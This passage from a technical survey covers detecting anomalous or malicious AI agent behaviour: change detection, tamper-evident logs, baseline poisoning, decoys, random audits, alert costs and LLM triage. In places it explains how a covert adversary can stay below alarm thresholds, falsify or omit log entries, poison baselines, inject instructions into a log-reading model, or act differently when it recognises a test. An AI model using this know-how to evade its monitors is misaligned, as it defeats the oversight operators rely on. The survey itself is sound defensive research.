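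When the change is fixed, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$, the average time between false alarms. A covert adversary can make the delay grow in proportion to $\gamma$, but only by making the change so small that the total damage grows no faster than about $\sqrt{\gamma}$. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to discrete-time observations, including exponentially distributed ones like the gaps between events in a Poisson process.

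For the earlier agent, which makes 30 calls an hour and triggers one false alarm every 158 hours, their formulas imply that an opponent can make at most about 53 extra calls on average before the alarm, whatever rate it chooses. Without a monitor, an opponent adding 60 calls an hour would make about 9,500 extra calls in 158 hours.

The figure of 53 assumes that the monitor is tuned to the exact change, so the limit for a real monitor would be higher. It also assumes that somebody acts on the alarm. The figure is reassuring only if serious harm takes many calls, as when an agent copies a large archive file by file. If a single call can cause serious harm, the operator has to check the call before it runs.

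### A detector that models an intruder's path

An anomaly detector flags harmless oddities as well as attacks. If the analyst can describe how an attacker would act, a likelihood ratio can compare how probable the record is under an attack with how probable it is under normal activity. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (Grana, Wolpert and colleagues, 2016) describes such a detector for intruders who have passed a network's outer defenses and are moving from computer to computer.

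In this model, computers send each other normal messages as Poisson processes with known rates. A compromised computer also sends malicious messages at a lower rate, and each of these compromises its recipient. The monitor records every message but cannot distinguish malicious messages from normal ones. To calculate the probability of the record under an attack, the detector averages over the possible orders and times of compromise. It then divides this by the probability of the record without an attack to get a score. Extra messages along a path from the first compromised computer raise the score, but an unusually quiet hour does not. The model assumes a single attacker, a known starting computer and no recovery.

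For a more realistic test, Grana and colleagues used Los Alamos login records. The records contained no attacks, so the researchers used them only for the layout and message rates of two busy parts of the network, each from one randomly chosen hour. They then simulated an hour of normal messages and added malicious ones at 10% of the normal rate. The likelihood ratio beat a detector that used only the probability of normal behavior for all ten of the attacker's starting points. For some starting points, however, the simpler detector did no better than guessing, and the likelihood ratio did only slightly better. From one, the attacker could reach only three of 21 computers, so the signal was weak.

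The comparison also gives the likelihood ratio an advantage, because the simpler detector flagged quiet periods as well as busy ones. Grana and colleagues note that a test for increases alone would avoid this. The test data also came from the same equations as the detector, so the results show the value of a correct attacker model but don't show that intruders follow this one.

In smaller simulated networks, the likelihood ratio still performed best when the malicious rates assumed in the attacker model had random errors of 10–30%. It was no longer clearly the best at false-positive rates below 5% when the model allowed for several paths but the attacker took only one.

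### A detector trained against a generator

Zhu, Yuchi and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Adversarial Anomaly Detection for One-Class Event Data*, had examples of fraud but no normal records. A department store had supplied 1,121 sequences of fraudulent card purchases, with an average of 21 purchases each. They trained two models against each other. A generator $G$ produces artificial sequences $z$, and a detector $D$, a Hawkes process with a neural kernel, assigns every sequence a log-likelihood $\ell_D$:

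$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{fraud}}[\ell_D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}[\ell_D(z)]$$

The detector learns to score real fraud above the artificial sequences, while the generator learns to produce sequences that score closer to real fraud. The artificial sequences therefore become difficult cases near the boundary of fraud. After each purchase, the detector raises an alarm if the log-likelihood of the sequence so far is higher than the average for artificial sequences with the same number of events.

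In tests, the detector had a higher F1 score than four other methods, generally before it had processed ten events. However, the "normal" test sequences were simulated Poisson processes. Honest customers also shop in bursts, so the detector may partly have learned to distinguish real purchases from simulated ones. The test also didn't include thieves who try to shop like the cardholder, because the generator imitates fraud rather than normal behavior.

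A company that monitors agents usually has the opposite mix of data, with many normal sessions and few attacks. It would need to supply difficult cases itself, for example by giving a red team details of how the monitor works and having them carry out harmless test attacks.

### Logs outside the agent's reach

Every detector depends on an accurate log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends restricting who can write to the log and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity center at NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

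One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a number computed from the previous entry, so that later edits can be detected. It cannot reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made an agent's harness omit or invent a message in 28 runs, and the hash chain passed verification every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

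Logs can be incomplete even without an adversary. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs with the unmodified SWE-agent harness, the log was missing tool calls the model had made. An event model would treat a missing call as a longer gap between events.

The proposed remedy is a second log, kept outside the harness, of what passes between the harness, the model and the environment. Comparing the two logs identified 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Detection was much less accurate when language models read only the harness's log. On a different set of records, one model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

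Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures cannot replace an independent record. Suppose an agent's signed log contains two approved emails. The log would look the same if the agent had sent a third, unapproved email and left it out, so nobody can confirm from this log alone that a person approved every email. If the mail gateway keeps its own log, the third email would appear there. An event monitor should therefore take its events from a gateway or the operating system where possible, and treat any mismatch with the agent's log as a warning.

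### Contaminated baselines

The sessions used to fit the baseline can also contain bad data. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.7 and turned 1% of the gaps between events into outliers. The estimated ratio stayed close to the true value with an exponential kernel but rose to about 0.98 with a power-law kernel, which was flexible enough to fit the outliers as part of the normal pattern. *Detection of intensity bursts using Hawkes processes* (2016) offers a robust fitting procedure that models a few bursts separately from ordinary self-excitation.

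Robust fitting works best against conspicuous outliers. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied how an adversary can shift a continually retrained detector by supplying some or all of its new data. Their detector averages recent data and flags anything too far from the average. They proved that an adversary who supplies all the new data can keep shifting the average, but one who supplies a small enough share can shift it only up to a fixed limit. For 20 attacks on web servers, the adversary would have needed about 5% to 15% of the traffic to succeed. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

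These percentages apply to a simple detector of web requests, but the principle also matters for agents. An agent supplies all of the training data for a baseline built only from its own log, but only 0.5% for a baseline pooled over 200 equally active agents. Pooling helps less if many copies of an agent share an unwanted aim, so the operator also needs the fixed reference model.

Kloft and Laskov also recommend suspending retraining when the false-positive rate rises. For agents, a harmless software update would trigger this rule too, and a person would have to find the cause before retraining resumed.

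### Undisclosed thresholds and random audits

The opponent that Ramtin and colleagues describe has to know the monitor's false-alarm setting, so operators gain some protection by keeping thresholds out of prompts and files that agents can read. But the defense should not depend on this secrecy. Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle that a security measure must remain effective even if the opponent knows how it works. The square-root limit meets this standard because it holds against an opponent who knows the normal timing exactly.

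Random audits do not depend on how a session scores. If reviewers fully examine a randomly chosen share $q$ of sessions and recognize misconduct with probability $r$, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad sessions is

$$1 - (1 - qr)^k$$

If $q$ = 2% and reviewers recognize every bad session they audit, the chance of catching at least one is 64% for 50 bad sessions and 95% for 150. If reviewers recognize only half of them, the chance for 50 falls to 39%. Audits complement an anomaly detector because an opponent who spreads harmful actions over more sessions to make each less conspicuous is more likely to have one audited. The operator should choose which sessions to audit after the sessions end, so that no agent can know in advance which ones reviewers will examine.

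### Decoys

A decoy is a fake resource, such as a password or file, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In an event model, using a decoy is a type of action with a normal intensity near zero, so a single use is strong evidence of anomalous behavior. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against a small language model that was told to export protected records from a mock service.

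| Defense | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key replaced by a decoy | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy added detection. Placement also mattered, since in an exploratory test the attacker did not use decoys that were off its path.

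Legitimate agents can also use decoys. In one trial, an agent that already had a valid key used the decoy key instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding reversibly, such as with the 15-minute block in these tests. The experiments used one artificial target and two small models, so stronger agents may behave differently.

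### Permissions and content as independent signals

An adversary who keeps to normal timing may still fail a permission check. Zhao and colleagues describe a policy under which a person must approve each external email's recipient and attachment in advance. A separate authorization server records the approval, and the mail gateway can check that record before delivering the email. If the email at the end of the invoice repair were addressed to a thief, it would fail this check despite its normal timing and type. The agent's own record of an approval would not be enough, because the agent could have falsified it.

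A content monitor adds a second check by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. If the timing monitor catches 30% of attacks, the content monitor catches 60%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 72%. An opponent who prepares for both monitors can design attacks that both miss, so the operator should measure combined recall on attacks designed to evade both. Using both can also increase false alarms, to as much as 2% of normal sessions if each monitor flags 1%.

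## The cost of false alarms and the experience of security operations

Every alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may interrupt useful work, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Because harmful sessions are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

### Base rates and precision

The CERT test set that Yuan and colleagues used had 68 malicious sessions among 142,600. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 61 of the malicious sessions and 1,425 normal ones, a precision of 4%. The same result follows from the odds that a session is malicious:

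$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The odds of anomalous behavior are about 1 to 2,100 before a flag and about 1 to 23 after one, because a flag from this detector multiplies them by 90. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.1% to 4.6%.

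Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten and catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means 66% of alarms are true. At 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are true. In his comparison, the anomaly detectors with the highest error rates were far from the 1 in 100,000 target, although an anomaly detector that modeled sequences of system calls came close.

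Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. AI agents also increase the number of records in this way. Elastic logged 13 million events in two months. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per event would turn those into about 13,000 false alarms, or more than 200 a day. Reviewing one day's alarms at 15 minutes each would take about 53 hours.

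The number of alarms also depends on whether the monitor scores single events or whole sessions. If Elastic's sessions averaged about 100 calls, as in *TraceLab*, the 13 million events would come from at most 130,000 sessions. A 0.1% false alarm rate per session would then produce about 130 false alarms in two months. But an alarm on a whole session comes later and gives the reviewer less idea of where to look.

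### When an alarm is worth investigating

Low precision does not necessarily make a monitor useless. Let $p$ be the probability that a session is harmful given the evidence, $C$ the cost of a review, and $L$ the loss that the review avoids if the session is harmful. A review is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a review costs $25 and reviewing a harmful session avoids a $5,000 loss, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. The base rate in the CERT test set is 0.048%, so a flag must raise the odds of harm about tenfold to justify a review. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it does so if the detector catches at least 10.5% of harmful sessions. In the earlier example, the 1,486 reviews would cost about $37,000 and avoid up to $306,000 in losses.

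This average can hide alarms that are not worth reviewing. If a lower threshold raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% and recall from 90% to 92%, only one or two of the roughly 1,430 additional alarms would be true. That is about 0.1%, well below the 0.5% needed to justify a review.

A review may also prevent only a small part of the total damage. If half the damage is done before the review and reviewers recognize only half of the harmful sessions, reviewing a harmful session saves $1,250 on average instead of $5,000. The threshold then rises to 2%, and the evidence must raise the odds about 43-fold.

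An anomaly score does not directly give $p$, because even a calibrated p-value doesn't show how many harmful sessions would look just as unusual. An operator can estimate that from past attacks or red-team tests, but the estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of examples.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A monitor can take stronger action than sending a session for review, but this costs more when the alarm is false. Here are invented costs for one company.

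| Response | Cost each time | Loss avoided if harmful | Use when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | $0 | $0 | – |
| Review | $25 | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| Review, and require approval for risky calls | $75 | $8,000 | 1.7% |
| Review, and suspend the agent | $500 | $10,000 | 21% |

Each threshold is the additional cost over the row above, divided by the additional loss avoided. The average alarm has a 4% probability of harm, so the company should require approval but let the agent continue. Suspending the agent after each of the 1,486 alarms would cost about $743,000 and avoid only $612,000 in losses.

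The operator could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. Because agents can do serious damage in seconds, requiring approval for risky calls is a safer way to gain time.

Cursor's hooks can block an agent's actions or require approval for them. If the program attached to a hook crashes, the action goes ahead by default, but a company can choose to have it blocked. Elastic considered blocking actions but chose only to log them at first, reasoning that developers would uninstall a system that slowed them down.

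### False alarms and benign triggers

Security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's systems for attacks, have long dealt with too many alarms. Junior analysts check new alerts and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) reports that labor accounts for 80% of these centers' budgets.

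*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security operations centers, mostly in Britain. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One participant estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

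The figure in the title of "99% False Positives" comes from a lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts distinguish false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected something that has a legitimate explanation. An alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep is a benign trigger. The researchers concluded that most of the alarms included in the 99% were benign triggers.

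Researchers may disagree about how serious the problem is partly because the term is vague. In an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), analysts did not consider false positives a major issue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large center to true attacks, but this figure does not show how many of the other alerts were benign triggers.

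Agent logs produce both false alarms and benign triggers. When Elastic searched for agents that read credentials, a broad search term also matched project files with "credentials" in their names. These were false alarms, and a narrower search removed them. Agents also constantly read real settings files that can contain passwords. These reads are benign triggers, because the agents need the connection settings.

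A better event model can reduce false alarms caused by poor intensity estimates, but it can't prevent all alerts on benign actions, because a rare action can have a good reason.

### Alert fatigue and grouping

Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with a constant stream of mostly harmless alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity ratings their tools assign. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Most of the evidence that analysts make worse decisions under these conditions comes from their own accounts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

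Security teams can fail to act on a correct alarm, as happened when customers' card data was stolen from the retailer Target in 2013. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled this feature. Many security operations centers avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made their analysts distrust the tools.

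Grouping related alerts can reduce analysts' workload. In risk-based alerting, each suspicious event adds to a score for the user or machine involved, and analysts are alerted only when the score is high enough. Vendors report large reductions in alerts, but Ndichu and colleagues found little independent evaluation of these products. They also describe DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once. On data from a real company, it reduced the workload by about 90%.

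For example, suppose the CERT test sessions came equally from 2,000 accounts and the 1,425 false alarms were spread among them at random. Only about 12 harmless accounts would have four or more alarms. The malicious sessions came from five insiders, who would average about 12 true alarms each. Analysts who reviewed only accounts with at least four alarms would therefore have fewer than 20 accounts to check, instead of 1,486 sessions.

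The actual reduction would be smaller because real false alarms are less evenly spread, with people in unusual jobs triggering more of them. This rule would also miss an attacker who needs only one session. For agents, a monitor could group alarms by user, task or software version, but an action that could cause serious harm on its own should still trigger an immediate alarm.

### Context and the quality of labels

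Analysts often need information from outside the log to decide whether an alarm is harmless. In one case from Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another security operations center investigated a flood of unusual network messages that the networking team, who sat next to the analysts, could not explain. The messages came from a newly installed security tool.

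For an agent, the most useful context would be the user's request, recent software updates, approvals and the behavior of similar agents. The monitor should also show which events raised the score. A monitor that uses an event model could list the calls with the lowest intensity or the longest rescaled gaps.

Analysts can judge an alarm correctly and still be wrong about its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) assessed six cases based on the center's own alarms. They correctly decided whether an alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the true cause. Expertise and confidence did not predict who would explain the alarms correctly. Some correct decisions may have been guesses, since there were only two choices,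 and the results may not apply to other centers.

Analysts' mistakes matter when a company uses their decisions to train or adjust its detector. If an analyst marks a session as harmless and wrongly attributes it to a software update, a new rule that ignores alarms after updates could hide a real attack. The way companies judge their analysts can also bias these labels. Some count the cases an analyst closes, which rewards quick decisions. Labels may also arrive late or become outdated as behavior changes.

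The labels are also biased because reviewers mostly examine sessions that the detector flagged. These labels can be used to estimate the detector's precision but not its recall, because nobody examines the attacks it missed. Random audits can reveal some of those attacks, but they are inefficient when attacks are rare. In the CERT example, about seven of the 141,000 unflagged sessions are malicious. A random audit of 2% of the unflagged sessions would require over 2,800 reviews and have only a 13% chance of including any of the seven. Auditing more of the sessions just below the threshold may find misses sooner, but the analyst must then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating recall.

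### Fixed review capacity

A company's reviewers of agent sessions, like a bank's card-fraud investigators, can check only a limited number of cases a day. If they can review 20 of 10,000 daily sessions, a detector that flags 100 does not help them. They need the 20 sessions most worth reviewing, so recall at a false-positive rate of about 0.2% matters much more than AUROC.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how well a detector ranks its top alerts, counting only as many as analysts can handle in a day. They found no public dataset with everything needed to test this, including analysts' decisions, details of their investigations and records over a long period. Several studies of how to choose alerts when analysts' time is limited used only simulations.

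The cost rule can show whether a team is too small or is reviewing too many sessions. For example, a team may have time to review 20 sessions, and a review may be worthwhile only if the session has at least a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the twenty-first session on the list has a 2% chance, the company would benefit from more reviewers. If the tenth has only a 0.2% chance, 20 reviews are too many.

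A temporary rise in alarms can also create a long backlog. Suppose the team normally gets 15 alarms a day and can review 20. If a software update causes 100 alarms a day for a week, 560 will remain unreviewed. Once alarms return to their normal rate, the team would have five spare reviews a day, so clearing the backlog would take 16 weeks. The team should therefore review the most serious new alarms first, instead of working through the backlog in order.

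### Triage by language models

Language models can summarize an alert, collect context or recommend whether to escalate it, but evidence on how much they help is still limited. Ndichu and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 149 novices, in which Microsoft's Security Copilot made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and the participants knew whether they were using it.

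In a separate field study, 45 analysts at one security operations center sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, most often to understand or write commands (31% of queries). The study did not measure whether the model improved their decisions. Both studies used GPT-4, so current models may help more.

*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared language models with conventional detectors on 75 login scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. The published rates imply these counts for the best language model, a set of rules and a statistical anomaly detector.

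| Detector | Anomalous cases caught, of 51 | Normal cases flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 |
| Wazuh (rules) | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch (statistical) | 13 | 0 |

The language model was much better at catching subtle cases, but it received a description of each scenario and a list of suspicious signs. Its false-positive rate of 8% is also uncertain because it is based on only 24 normal cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%.

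If the model had the same recall and false-positive rate on the CERT test set, it would do badly on its own but could be useful after an event monitor. The table assumes that the model and the monitor make independent errors.

| Method | Sessions for people to review | Malicious sessions among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event monitor | 1,486 | 61 | 4% |
| Language model | 11,938 | 60 | 0.5% |
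| Event monitor, then language model | 173 | 54 | 31% |

If the language model were used alone, reviewing every session it flagged at $25 each would cost about as much as the losses avoided. Using the event monitor first reduces reviews to 173, but the language model then filters out seven of the true alarms. It also protects privacy, since the language model reads the content of only about 1% of sessions.

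The independence assumption is optimistic, because a language model may also misclassify benign sessions that an event model scores as unusual. If the language model wrongly flagged 30% of the false alarms it received, precision would fall to 11%.

Attackers may also target the language model that reads an agent's log, because the log can contain text from a malicious web page, including instructions for the model. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support letting AI make high-stakes security decisions without people. They recommend measures such as requiring the model to cite its evidence and having a person review its conclusions. For agent alarms, a cautious design would let the model rank cases and add context but not permanently dismiss serious ones.

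### Extending behavior analytics to agents

User and entity behavior analytics products score how unusual the activity of each user or machine is, and can combine this score with other information, such as the account's privileges. Coding agents complicate this because they usually run under a developer's account. Elastic explains that an agent's commands look the same as the developer's own to ordinary endpoint security software. A developer who starts using an agent may therefore suddenly seem to work much faster, and the agent's activity then becomes part of the developer's baseline.

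Elastic's logging script records which agent acted and whether it ran in the code editor, on the command line or remotely. Nearly a fifth of all events came from the command line, and a monitor that covered only the editor would have missed them. An analyst could use these labels to fit separate baselines for people and agents, though Elastic uses saved searches and dashboards rather than a fitted event model.

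According to Elastic, several major security vendors now offer tools that find AI software on company machines. These tools show where agents are installed but not what they do. Comparing their results with the action logs can reveal agents that are not being logged.

Agents do unusual things often enough to limit what these products can infer from rarity. Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers, which give agents access to outside tools and data, and 86% of them had only one or two users. Flagging every server that is rare within the company would therefore produce many alarms about harmless activity. The reviewer would also need to know who runs the server and what data it can reach.

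Agent logs also reveal how individual employees work. Elastic gave only the small team that runs the logging system access to the logs, and it told employees before the rollout what it would collect. A company that adds behavior scores should take similar care, because an unusual agent session could otherwise count against the employee who started it.

### Pausing and replaying agents

An operator can investigate an agent in ways that would be impractical with an employee. Pausing an agent does not accuse a person of misconduct, and the agent may be able to resume where it stopped. But the pause can delay people or other systems that depend on the result. Stopping halfway through a database update could also cause damage, so the operator should pause the agent only at safe points.

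The operator can also rerun the same task in an isolated environment, with harmless substitutes for tools that send messages or change data. If the agent repeats the suspicious action, reviewers can look for the cause by removing a file or changing the instructions. These tests could provide more reliable labels than an analyst's explanation of a single event.

A harmless replay does not prove that the original session was harmless, because agents can act differently each time. If an agent takes a harmful action in 20% of runs, ten replays have an 11% chance of showing none. A replay may also be harmless because the agent recognizes the test environment or because the web page that misled it has changed.

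A complete log makes investigation and replay easier. Unlike an employee's work, nearly everything an agent does passes through software that can record it, along with the user's request and the results of the agent's tools. But a log that contains only metadata, like Elastic's, is not enough to reconstruct a session. A company could encrypt the full record and let reviewers open it only after an alarm or for a random audit, so they have the context they need without reading every session.
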